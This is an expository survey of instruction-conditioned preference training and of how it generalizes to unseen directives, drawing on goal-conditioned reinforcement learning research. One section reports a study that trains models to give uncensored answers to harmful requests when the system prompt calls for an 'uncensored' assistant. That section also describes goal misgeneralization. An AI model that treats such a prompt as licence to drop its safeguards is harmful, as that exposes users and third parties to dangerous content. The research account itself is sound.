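# Generalization to New Instructions in Instruction-Conditioned Preference Training

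## Preference training with a directive in the input, and what makes a directive new

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large corpus and gains most of its knowledge. Developers then adjust its behavior with smaller, more deliberately chosen datasets. Much of this later work is preference training, in which a person or another model compares two responses to the same input, and training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. The comparisons normally express one general standard, such as helpfulness, so the model learns one way of behaving.

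Another approach is to put the standard in the input. The text that states the standard is a *directive*, such as "Answer in under fifty words" or a page of rules on how much violence a game studio accepts in its scripts. Some authors call it an instruction, principle, constraint, system message or safety config. The *request* is the user's question or task, which the directive governs. *Directive-conditioned preference training* is training on preferences that hold under a directive given in the input, so the same two responses can rank in opposite orders under different directives. One model could then serve people with incompatible standards, and changing a standard would require editing a sentence instead of training the model again. But nobody can include every possible directive in the training data, so the approach is useful only if the model also follows directives it never trained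 on.

### The training example and the loss

A training example has four parts: a directive $s$, a request $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) built 122,000 examples of this form. Their directives describe which risky content the model may produce, and they go in the system message, where developers put standing instructions ahead of the conversation. In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write three system messages for each of about 66,000 requests, plus a response to suit each message. For every request, they picked one system message and used its response as the preferred one and a response to one of the other two messages as the rejected one. So the rejected response is usually a decent answer, but one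 written for a different directive.

Most methods then assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score $r(s,x,y)$ and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid s,x) = \sigma\big(r(s,x,y_1) - r(s,x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ given the directive and the request. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of two points gives 0.88.

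One can use this to train a *reward model*, which reads a directive, a request and a finished response and outputs the score. Its loss on one example is $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(s,x,y^+) - r_\phi(s,x,y^-))$, where $\phi$ stands for its parameters. Or one can train the *policy*, the model that writes the responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do that without a separate reward model. With the directive added, their loss (DPO for short) is

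$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,x,y^+,y^-)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid s,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid s,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid s,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid s,x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid s,x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of that model from before preference training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. $D$ is the dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.

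The derivation matters for what follows. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual aim of reinforcement learning on preferences: high reward, minus a penalty (weighted by $\beta$) for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy for that aim has a known form, and solving it for the reward gives

$$r(s,x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid s,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid s,x)} + \beta \log Z(s,x)$$

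The term $Z$ sums over every possible response, so computing it is impractical. But $Z$ depends only on the directive and the request, which both responses share, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards.

Every term in the loss therefore compares two responses under the same directive, so a model can learn the difference between two directives only from separate examples in which responses are ranked differently under each. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) drop the requirement of a shared directive and have raters choose between two instruction-response pairs whose instructions may differ. The ordinary comparison is the special case in which the two instructions are the same.

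DPO is still used. *Olmo 3* (2025), which presents a family of open models, describes a DPO stage with 150,000 to 260,000 pairs and a version of the loss that divides by response length. Some newer recipes use preference training for only some constraints. *STAIF* (2026) uses it for subjective constraints, then uses reinforcement learning with automatic checks for objective ones.

Results for reward models do not automatically hold for policies. A reward model only has to score how well a response suits the directive, whereas a policy has to write a suitable response. A DPO policy contains an implicit reward, the $\beta \log$ ratio above, so one can test it as a ranker too. But a policy that ranks two given responses correctly can still write a bad third one, because the loss constrains only the responses in the data. Lee and colleagues trained both kinds of model on their dataset and used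 the reward model to pick the best of several samples from the policy.

### Label flips

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example of a preference that depends on the directive. The request asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers vitamin C, manganese and the topping's origin in Canada in the 1960s. The other covers demand, sales and what the topping does for pizzerias. The first response is preferred if the directive asks for nutritional facts and historical data, and the second if it asks for the economic impact on the food industry. This is a *label flip*, a pair of responses whose preferred member changes when the directive changes. The two training examples share the request and both responses, so only the directive can account for the change of label.

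Gallego (2024), in *Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, measured the effect of swapping preference labels when the system prompt changes. Each training pair held an uncensored answer to a request and a safe revision of it. In one run, every pair came with a system prompt that asked for harmless behavior, and the safe revision was preferred. In the other run, each pair appeared a second time with a system prompt for an "uncensored" assistant and the labels swapped. He then tested the models on harmful requests under both prompts. The table gives the share of responses that matched the system prompt the model was given.

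| Model and training | Harmless prompt | Uncensored prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, before | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Same, without flips | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Same, with flips | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SOLAR-Instruct-10.7B, before | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Same, without flips | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Same, with flips | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The runs with flips included both prompts in training, so their scores provide no evidence about new directives. The runs without flips are more informative. In those runs, training on one-sided pairs nearly eliminated the obedience the models already had.

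Whether two directives can flip a pair depends on which responses each one permits. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts the relationships between directives into containment, partial overlap and disjointness. "Under 100 words" and "under 200 words" are an example of containment. Every response that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, so an 80-word response beats a 150-word one under the first and ties with it under the second. "Mention vitamin C" and "mention Canada" partially overlap, and they flip a pair only when one response satisfies just the first directive and the other satisfies just the second. "All capitals" and "all lower case" are disjoint. No response satisfies both, so a pair flips whenever one response satisfies the first and the other satisfies the second.

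Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on all these types, then repeated the training with each type left out in turn. The model trained on all types satisfied every constraint in 90.7% of the instructions in a held-out part of IFEval, a test with constraints that code can check. Leaving out the disjoint type lowered this figure the most, to 82.9%, while leaving out any other type lowered it to between 84.3% and 85.9%. The test set has only 108 instructions, so the two worst results differ by just one or two instructions. This is weak evidence for ranking the types, though variety seems to help.

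### What ignoring the directive costs

How hard training pushes a model to read the directive depends on how often labels flip. Suppose response A beats response B under 90% of the directives in the data. A model that ignores the directive has to assign one probability $p$ to "A wins" in every case, and its average log loss is

$$-0.9 \ln p - 0.1 \ln (1-p)$$

This loss is lowest at $p = 0.9$, where it equals 0.325 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). If A wins for half of the directives, the lowest loss is 0.693 nats, at $p = 0.5$, which is the same as guessing. A model that reads the directive perfectly can get close to zero loss in both cases, so the training incentive to read it is a loss reduction of nearly 0.325 nats in the first case and nearly 0.693 in the second.

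| Share of directives under which A wins | Lowest loss without reading the directive (nats) | Accuracy without reading it |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.056 | 99% |
| 95% | 0.199 | 95% |
| 90% | 0.325 | 90% |
| 75% | 0.562 | 75% |
| 50% | 0.693 | 50% |

Existing datasets fall near both ends of this table. Pitis and colleagues built one in which each response in a pair has a directive that favors it, and nine models scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on it when they were not given the directive. On an older dataset, Preference Bench, the same models scored 0.80 to 0.95 without the directive, and adding it changed no model's score by much more than 0.02. A high score on Preference Bench is therefore weak evidence that a model uses directives.

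The calculation assumes that the request gives no clue to the directive. If each request comes with only one directive, no label ever flips, and a model can bring the loss close to zero without reading the directive at all. The cleanest demonstration comes from robots. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a robot policy on camera images with the written instruction hidden. On three parts of the LIBERO benchmark, where each scene goes with one task, it succeeded 86.0% to 99.6% of the time, within eight points of a version that could read instructions. On the fourth part several tasks share a scene, and there it managed 9.8%, against 97.4% with instructions. Lian and colleagues put the reason as a bound:

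$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side measures how much the action $a$ reveals about the instruction $\ell$ when the scene $v$ is known. It cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction given the scene, which is zero if the scene determines the instruction. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019) makes the more general point that a model learning from many tasks can ignore the task information unless the tasks are mutually exclusive, meaning that no single model could solve them all at once.

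For language models, the remedy is to vary the directive while keeping the request fixed. Zhang and colleagues pair each request with directives that allow its content and directives that forbid it, and score responses so that the preferred one changes with the directive. A response gets a small penalty for risky content that the directive allows, a medium one for failing to address the request, and a large one for content that the directive forbids. A violent scene therefore scores higher than a refusal when the directive allows violence, and lower when the directive forbids it. In *A Framework for Switchable LLM Alignment via CITA*, Wanaskar, Jena and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to testing models, pairing each of 300 requests with ten directives.

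Frequent flips make a model use the directive, but not necessarily its meaning, since the model could memorize which ranking goes with each training directive, as if the directives were code numbers. Something like this seems to happen in robots. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a robot policy called π0.5 under two changes. When objects swapped places, the policy still succeeded 17% to 38% of the time on three of the four LIBERO suites. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, it succeeded 0% or 1% of the time on all four.

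### Directives as goals

This setup closely resembles one in reinforcement learning, where a *goal-conditioned policy* is an agent that receives a goal as an input and chooses actions to reach it. The directive corresponds to the goal, the request to the situation, the response to the action, and satisfying the directive to reaching the goal. Techniques also carry over, such as hindsight relabeling, which replaces the goal attached to an attempt with one that the attempt did reach. Findings about unseen goals in robots and games suggest predictions about unseen directives, but they are only predictions because the correspondence is loose in several places.

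A simulator can usually check whether an agent reached its goal, but deciding whether a response satisfies a directive often takes judgment, and raters are unreliable. Pitis and colleagues put agreement between human annotators at about 65% on typical comparisons without a stated context, and Bansal and colleagues measured 69% on theirs. Model judges also make errors. When Li and colleagues had one decide whether 108 responses followed their instructions, it disagreed with IFEval's official checks on 33 of them, mostly by rejecting responses that were fine. Longer directives lead to more errors. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, gave judges a user profile with around 200 statements of values plus some preferences about style. The best judges chose the right response less than 75% of the time, but over 99% of the time when they saw only the relevant part. (The second figure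 is high partly because the dataset kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 ranked perfectly from the relevant part.) A model may therefore fail on a new directive because it was trained on incorrect labels.

Most preference training also differs in having a single step. A robot passes through many states on the way to its goal and can recover from a mistake, whereas DPO makes one comparison between whole responses. This gap is narrowing as models take on longer tasks. *AdaPRA* (2026) uses a reward model that applies rubrics to long sequences of agent actions, and contrasts it with earlier reward models, which apply written principles to one final response.

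The comparison with robot policies is probably loosest on pretraining. A robot policy that starts from scratch knows nothing about its goals, while a pretrained language model already understands many directives. Pitis and colleagues show how large this head start can be. Adding the directive to the input raised an ordinary reward model's accuracy from 0.51 to 0.87 without any training on their flipped pairs. Training on those pairs brought it to 0.985, so about three quarters of the improvement over guessing was there beforehand. When a model obeys a held-out directive, the first thing to check is how well it did before preference training.

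### How a directive can be new

A *held-out directive* is one that experimenters use for testing but not for training. The term covers very different cases. Suppose the training directives concern length (50 or 100 words), tone (formal or friendly) and layout (list or paragraph), with at most two of these at once.

| Kind of novelty | Directive at test time |
|---|---|
| Rewording | "Fifty words at most", after training on "use no more than 50 words" |
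| New value of a familiar factor | "Use no more than 75 words" |
| Recombination | "Formal, no more than 50 words", after training on each part but never on both together |
| More constraints than in training | Length, tone and layout all at once |
| Reversal or exception | "Formal, except in the greeting", or "give the answer a careful writer would avoid" |
| Wholly new factor | "Give a source for every claim" |

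The robot literature uses a shorter list. Xu and colleagues say policies fail on paraphrases, new objects and new compositions. The other kinds also matter for language models, and one dataset can contain several kinds. Zhang and colleagues use ten templates to express any subset of eight risk categories, which gives 2,560 directives. A new template would be a rewording, and a new subset of familiar categories would be a recombination. They held out three whole categories (weapons, drugs and sexual content), which counts as a new value if the factor is "which risks are allowed", or a new factor if each risk is a separate factor. The classification depends on how one divides directives into factors, and authors rarely state their choice.

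An "unseen" instruction can also be very similar to those in training. Lee and colleagues tested on 921 unseen system messages, but their training data contain almost 800,000 distinct values under four broad dimensions such as style and background knowledge. A message's exact text may well be new even though everything it specifies closely resembles something in training.

Reversals deserve their own row because they can be hard even when their wording is familiar. Pitis and colleagues told reward models that they were collecting bad examples and that poor responses should get the higher ratings. On ordinary human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a model that followed this directive would agree with the original labels well under half the time. Their ordinary reward model still agreed 65% of the time, the one trained on flipped pairs agreed 52% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo agreed 39% of the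 time.

A model that fails a new directive may be attempting it and falling short (a *capability failure*), or competently pursuing a different aim that fitted the training data equally well (*goal misgeneralization*). Gallego's models trained without flips seem to show goal misgeneralization. "Be safe whatever the prompt" and "follow the prompt" fitted their training pairs equally well, and the uncensored prompt was new to them. Lost ability is an unlikely explanation, because the same base models could still write uncensored answers after training on the same pairs with flips.

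## Unseen goals in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

Researchers have studied how agents handle new goals in mazes and simulated robot tasks for more than a decade. Most of these agents have no pretraining, so they must rely on what they learned from the training goals to succeed on a new one.

### One value function for many goals

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, picks an action and sometimes receives a reward. A *value function* estimates the total reward the agent can expect from a given state, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 on reaching goal $g$, and each further step of delay multiplies that reward by a discount $\gamma$ slightly below 1. In a predictable world, the best achievable value from state $s$ is

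$$V(s,g) = \gamma^{\,k(s,g)-1}$$

where $k(s,g)$ is the number of steps on the shortest route. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a goal one step away has value 1 and a goal ten steps away has value 0.39. An agent that knows these values can reach the goal by always moving to the neighboring state with the highest value, so a value function over goals also provides a goal-conditioned policy.

An agent that learns a separate value function for each goal has none for a goal outside training. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) instead used one network for all goals. One part of the network turns the state into a short vector, another does the same for the goal, and the product of the two vectors gives the value. These values can be arranged in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. Neighboring goals have similar columns, so a short vector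 for each row and each column can reproduce most of the table, including cells the network never trained on.

How well an agent generalizes to unseen goals depends on what was missing from training. When only some pairings of states and goals were missing, the agent still did well if it had trained on about a quarter of the pairs. A network trained on a random half of the positions in a small grid as goals also behaved usefully on the other half. But when all the training goals lay in three rooms of a four-room maze, performance on goals in the fourth room was 24% (±8 points), on a scale where random movement scores 0 and perfect behavior scores 100. Even this score required a favorable setup, in which training included the fourth room's states and the network used shared features for states and goals.

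If directives work the same way, a model trained on limits of 50 and 100 words should easily handle a limit of 75, but a wholly new factor such as "give a source for every claim" should be much harder. The analogy may not hold, because directives with similar wording can call for different responses. Adjacent squares in a grid usually call for the same moves, but "formal, including the greeting" and "formal, except in the greeting" differ by only a few words and call for different greetings. Pretraining could help with new factors such as sourcing, since the pretraining data contains plenty of text with sources, much as Schaul's agent had already encountered the fourth room's states.

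### Weighted imitation and pessimism

In *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (2023), Yang, Lin and colleagues compared ways to learn *offline*, from a fixed set of recorded attempts. DPO also learns from a fixed dataset. Plain imitation copies the recorded action for each state and goal. Weighted imitation gives more weight to actions with a high *advantage*, meaning they lead to more reward than the policy's usual behavior in that state. Pessimistic value learning lowers its value estimates for actions unlike the recorded ones, because those estimates are most likely to be wrong.

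A small example shows how these methods differ. A point moves on a plane, and the training goals lie mostly on the upper half of a circle, while the test goals lie all the way around. The right rule is to move toward the goal. Plain imitation found this rule from clean expert data but copied the noise in worse data. The pessimistic learner stayed in the upper half when trained on clean expert data and reached the lower half fairly well only when the data were plentiful and varied. Weighted imitation did well on every dataset.

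Yang and colleagues then treat the problem as domain generalization, the study of models that train on some data sources and must work on others. They assume that one expert policy $\pi_E$ is right for both old and new goals, so only the mix of states and goals changes. With high probability, the value that a learned policy $\pi$ loses relative to the expert is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[\hat\varepsilon(\hat\pi_E,\pi) + \varepsilon(\hat\pi_E,\pi_E) + d_1(\mathcal{T},\mathcal{S}) + \sqrt{\frac{\log 2|\Pi| + \log (1/\delta)}{2m}}\right]$$

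Here $\hat\pi_E$ is the stand-in expert that the policy imitates. The terms in brackets measure, in order:

- how badly the policy imitates the stand-in
- how far the stand-in is from the true expert
- how far the test distribution $\mathcal{T}$ of states and goals is from the training distribution $\mathcal{S}$
- the error from having only $m$ samples, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails.

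$R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step.

The bound is helpful when old and new goals overlap. If they are completely separate, $d_1$ takes its maximum value of 2 and the bound is at least $4R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. No policy can lose more than $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound rules nothing out. Yang and colleagues also prove that giving rare state-goal pairs more weight, until all pairs count equally, reduces the worst-case shift. That could justify giving rare directives more weight in training, but no weighting can help with a directive that has no examples.

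Their main experiment used simulated robot arms and a simulated robot hand on 26 tasks. Nine tasks had goals from the region covered in training, and 17 did not. In one group of tasks, for example, the robot trained only on pushing a box around the right side of a table and was tested with the box or its target on the left. The table gives average success rates, and its last column is the rate on the 17 held-out tasks divided by the rate on the nine familiar ones.

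| Method | Type | Familiar goals | Held-out goals | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT (their method, best version) | Weighted imitation | 91.2% | 70.9% | 78% |
| WGCSL | Weighted imitation | 88.1% | 62.1% | 70% |
| GoFAR | Weighted imitation | 83.3% | 40.5% | 49% |
| CQL+HER | Pessimistic values | 68.7% | 46.5% | 68% |
| MSG+HER | Pessimistic values | 68.5% | 43.1% | 63% |
| GCSL | Plain imitation, relabeled goals | 62.3% | 28.8% | 46% |
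| BC | Plain imitation | 59.5% | 21.7% | 36% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that weighted imitation generalizes better than pessimism. Their best methods support this, but the overall comparison is less clear. WGCSL beats CQL+HER by 16 points on held-out goals, though it also leads by 19 points on familiar ones, and both methods keep nearly the same share of their success when moved from familiar to held-out goals. GoFAR also uses weighted imitation, yet it does worse on held-out goals than both pessimistic methods.

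The experiments that added one component at a time are more informative. Adding advantage weights to imitation with relabeled goals raised held-out success from 28.8% to 53.1%, while extra weight on uncertain state-goal pairs added only 4.5 points. This suggests that, in preference training, choosing good preferred responses may matter more than rebalancing the directives. But advantage weights favor the better recorded actions, and mistaken preference labels may not do the same kind of harm as poor actions. The result on pessimism is even harder to apply to preference training, because pessimism keeps a robot close to its recorded attempts, whereas the penalty in DPO keeps a language model close to the pretrained model, which may already follow the new directive.

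Later work has mostly turned to longer tasks and new combinations, often on OGBench, a 2024 benchmark of mazes and object manipulation. Plain imitation does badly there too. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026), it succeeded 29% of the time in a medium-sized maze with a four-legged robot, while the other methods succeeded 71% to 97% of the time. Several of those methods learn values, so value learning clearly does not in itself prevent a policy from reaching many goals. However, these tasks do not hold out a whole region as the 2023 tests did, so they do not settle the comparison with pessimism.

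### From nearby goals to distant ones

A goal can also be new because it is farther away than any in training. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, identify a property that would let an agent reach such goals. A policy has *planning invariance* if it takes the same action whether its input is the final goal $g$ or a waypoint $w$ that a planner has picked on the way there:

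$$\pi(a \mid s,g) = \pi(a \mid s,w), \qquad w = \text{PLAN}(s,g)$$

Suppose a policy is invariant in the sense that it takes the same action toward a goal as toward a waypoint on the way there, just as someone walking to a station by way of the post office takes the same first step toward either. Suppose also that it acts perfectly whenever the goal is less than a distance $c$ away. A goal at nearly twice that distance has a waypoint about halfway, within $c$. The policy takes the right action toward the waypoint, and by invariance it takes the same action toward the goal. When it reaches the waypoint, it has less than $c$ left to go. So the policy is perfect up to $2c$, and the same argument extends this to $4c$, $8c$ and so on.

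Myers and colleagues get this property by using networks whose estimated distances always satisfy the triangle inequality, $d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g)$. Such a distance is a *quasimetric*, which, unlike an ordinary distance, can differ between going from $s$ to $g$ and going from $g$ to $s$. The policy picks the action that most reduces the distance to the goal.

The proof assumes that the policy succeeds on short trips from every starting point. A policy that moves at random is invariant to planning because it ignores the goal, but it fails on short trips, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The theorem also covers only new pairs of familiar states, not states the agent has never seen.

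In practice, agents lose some success each time the distance to the goal doubles, and Myers and colleagues call the fraction that remains $\eta$. In a small navigation task, $\eta$ was about 0.8 for a quasimetric network and about 0.5 for networks that used straight-line distance between their internal vectors. If these rates held steady, three doublings would leave the quasimetric network with about 51% of its original success and the others with about 12.5%. The methods with higher $\eta$ also gained less from an added planner, as the theory predicts. With a simulated four-legged robot trained on goals up to 10 meters away, some methods still worked beyond that distance, but all of them lost some success.

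Quasimetrics do not always help. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) found that using a quasimetric lowered success in a grid world where the agent moves boxes. They suspect this is because every route there is equally long in both directions, so allowing distances to differ by direction only complicates learning.

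Training on distant goals can also make a policy worse at reaching nearby ones. Zhou and colleagues trained imitation policies on goals from increasingly late points in each recorded attempt, then tested them with a perfect planner that always supplied a nearby subgoal. Success on the same test fell severely as the training goals became more distant. The explanation involves the same quantity as the LangForce bound, the information that the goal gives about the action once the state is known. This information cannot increase as the goal moves further into the future, and it decreases when different routes lead to the same place. A robot can put three blocks in their places in up to six orders, so the final arrangement reveals little about which block to lift first. The policy therefore learns to rely on the current state and becomes less sensitive to all goals, including near ones. Reinforcement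 learning reduced the drop in success. Training the policy to respond to the state as a short-range policy does also reduced it, raising success with three blocks from 4% to 30%.

This last finding suggests that training mostly on vague directives such as "be clear and useful", which many different responses satisfy, might weaken obedience to precise ones. But this argument overlooks that preference training also includes a rejected response. A vague directive can still clearly favor one of two given responses, so the important factor is how much it reveals about the label.

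Horizon generalization is harder to apply to instructions, because a single response has no route or waypoints. The closest match may be an instruction with many constraints, which a model could satisfy by revising a draft for one constraint at a time. A model with something like planning invariance would do as well in one attempt as through these revisions, which is easy to test. The match is imperfect because one revision can undo another, whereas a waypoint on the shortest route never takes an agent farther from its goal. For example, cutting a draft to 50 words can remove a formal greeting added earlier. Myers and colleagues leave language-based agents to future work.

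### Stitching

An agent may have seen how to get from A to B in one attempt and from B to C in another, but never from A to C. Joining the two parts is called *stitching*. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a kind of generalization in which the agent is tested on a state and a goal that both appeared in the recorded attempts, but never in the same one.

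Plain imitation takes a state and action from an attempt, picks a later state from the same attempt as the goal, and makes the recorded action more probable for that pair:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,g)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s,g)\right]$$

Ghugare and colleagues give an example with five states. Some recorded attempts go from state 2 to state 3 and others from 3 to 4, but none goes from 2 to 4. The pair (2, 4) therefore never enters the training objective, however many attempts one records. The policy might still choose the right action for that pair, but the objective allows any action.

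*Temporal-difference learning* (TD) does have a mechanism for this. It updates the value of an action using the estimated value of the next state, for the same goal:

$$Q(s,a,g) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s',a',g)$$

Here $Q$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$, $r$ is the reward, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. State 3 gains value for goal 4 from the second set of attempts, and state 2 then gains value from state 3, although no single attempt links state 2 to the goal.

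Ghugare and colleagues had to build new maze datasets to test imitation, because most test pairs in a popular benchmark already occurred in its training data. Imitation struggled on the new datasets. Ten times more data barely helped, and extra layers did not help. It helped more to replace the original goal with a later state from another attempt that had passed close to that goal. This change improved one imitation method on five of six maze tasks.

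Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that TD and other methods differ less sharply than is usually claimed. In one test, an agent learned to carry boxes between adjacent quarters of a grid and then had to carry them to the diagonally opposite quarter. TD was almost perfect with one box but failed completely with four, partly because moving the boxes one at a time produced arrangements that never occurred in training. In another test, the agent trained with one of three boxes already in place and then had to move all three. Most of the methods without TD succeeded too, and larger value networks narrowed the gap between training and test performance. This does not contradict the earlier result about extra layers, since those were in an imitation policy. Also, every arrangement the agent could meet in the three-box test had already appeared in training.

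The most recent work suggests that imitation can stitch if it is given the missing pairs. Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, trained a model to predict which states an agent could reach by switching between recorded behaviors, and used its predictions as extra goals for imitation. On OGBench tasks that require stitching, average success rose from 31% to 79% in navigation, from 29% to 56% in tasks with image inputs, and from 13% to 52% in manipulation. The prediction model itself still depended on TD-style learning. Value-based methods also keep an advantage on some tasks. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one of them, HIQL, beat the paper's own planner on some mazes with a four-legged robot or a humanoid.

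*Temporal Representation Alignment* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) extends stitching to language. It trained a robot by imitation while also pulling together the robot's internal vectors for present states, future states and the matching instructions. The test tasks combined steps that the robot had learned separately. It succeeded every time when told to put the spoons on the towels, compared with 20% for plain imitation of language instructions, and 60% of the time when told to take an item out of a drawer, compared with 0%. The uncertainty in the success rates is often around 20 points, but the improvement across 13 tasks was over 40%. For tasks twice as long as those in training, the paper's theory allows an extra error of up to 0.25, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible, and this bound approaches 1 as tasks get longer.

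The analogous case for language models is a recombined directive, such as "formal, no more than 50 words" after training on each part alone. The DPO loss compares responses under one directive at a time, so like plain imitation it has no term that joins what the model learned under two directives. Training on some combined directives should therefore help more than training on more examples of the separate parts. The analogy is uncertain because a robot carries out the parts of a stitched task one after another, whereas a single response has to satisfy both parts of a directive at once. There is no shared middle state through which TD could pass value from one part to the other, so success would have to come from how the model represents the directives, or from abilities it had before preference training.

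## Relabeling outputs with the directive they satisfied

A response that fails its directive usually satisfies a different one. For example, an 80-word answer breaks a 50-word limit but meets a 100-word limit. Hindsight relabeling replaces the original directive with one the response satisfies, then trains on the pair as a success. This creates new pairings of directives and responses without any new writing. A lack of such pairings limited plain imitation in the stitching experiments.

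### From reached goals to satisfied directives

The technique comes from Hindsight Experience Replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues published in 2017 for agents that rarely reach their goals. It works as follows:

1. The agent pursues a goal, and the algorithm stores every step: the state, the action, the next state, the goal and the reward.
2. The algorithm picks a state that the agent did reach in that attempt.
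3. It stores the same steps again with this state as the goal, and recalculates the rewards.
4. The agent trains on both copies.

If a robot is told to push a box left but pushes it right, it earns no reward in the first copy, which keeps the original goal, and earns one in the second, where the goal is changed to pushing right. The second copy is still accurate because the same push would have moved the box the same way whatever the goal was.

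Step 2 is the hard part with text, because a program or another model has to work out which directives a paragraph satisfies. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of this difficulty by using only two directives. The model answers a question under the directive "Generate a correct answer to this problem", and a script checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, the script changes the directive to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem", which the answer satisfies. The model then learns by imitation from all the pairs of directive and answer, and the cycle repeats. The team knew of no earlier work that applied hindsight relabeling to language models.

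A model could still give the same answer under both directives, so they added a contrastive term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\sum_i \log \frac{\pi(y_i\mid s_i,x_i)}{\sum_k \pi(y_i\mid s_k,x_k)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all directives and requests in a batch. The loss is low when each response is probable under its own directive and request and improbable under the others. But most other examples in a batch have different requests, so a model can lower this loss partly by matching responses to requests, without using the directive.

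FLAN-T5-large, a small language model, was trained separately on each of 12 reasoning tasks. Its average accuracy rose from 27% to 68%, compared with 56% for a method that discards wrong answers and imitates only correct ones. More than half of the 12-point lead comes from two tasks about tracking objects through a series of swaps. The result also depends on label smoothing, which keeps a model from becoming too certain of any one output. Without it, accuracy on one logic task fell from 92% to 23%. The paper reports no run without the contrastive term, so that term's contribution is unknown.

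### Dropping the constraints that a response missed

There are more ways to relabel a response when its directive has several constraints. In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) delete the constraints a response missed and keep the rest.

Suppose the directive is "Formal, no more than 50 words, give a source for every claim", and the model writes a formal 45-word answer without sources. If the reward requires all three constraints to be met, this answer earns 0. Partial credit would give it two thirds, but would give the same score to an informal 45-word answer with sources. The score therefore does not show which constraint failed. After relabeling, the directive is "Formal, no more than 50 words", and the same answer earns 1. The original copy stays in the training data with its reward of 0.

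Let $s$ be the original directive and $s'$ the shortened one. Zhang, Yao and colleagues show that for a relabeled response $y$, training increases the quantity

$$\alpha\,\pi(y\mid s',x) - \beta\,\pi(y\mid s,x)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive weights that depend on the rewards. The response becomes more probable under the short directive and less probable under the long one. The two directives differ only in the request for sources, so the model can learn that this request counts against an answer without any.

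The model cannot learn from this example what a good source looks like or how to fit one into 50 words. Suppose that, under the full directive, it writes the unsourced answer 90% of the time, some other unsatisfactory answer 9.9% of the time, and a properly sourced one 0.1% of the time. If training halves the probability of the unsourced answer to 45% and the other answers share the freed probability in proportion, sourced answers rise only to 0.55%, while other failures rise to about 54%. A network may not share the probability this evenly, and pretraining may steer the network toward sources, but the relabeled example does not provide that knowledge. The main benefit comes later, if the model happens to write a sourced answer and earns a reward for it.

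A method that only imitates the relabeled copy never lowers the answer's probability under the full directive, so it loses even the contrast between the two directives. Another option is to negate the missed constraint, as the 2023 method does with correctness. For example, relabeling the directive as "Formal, no more than 50 words, no sources" would at least train the model to distinguish a request for sources from a request to leave them out.

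The example may also teach little about the two constraints the answer met. If the model's answers to this question are always formal and under 50 words, it would have met both constraints even if the prompt had omitted them. Relabeling teaches a model to use a directive only if the model's responses vary in the attribute the directive specifies.

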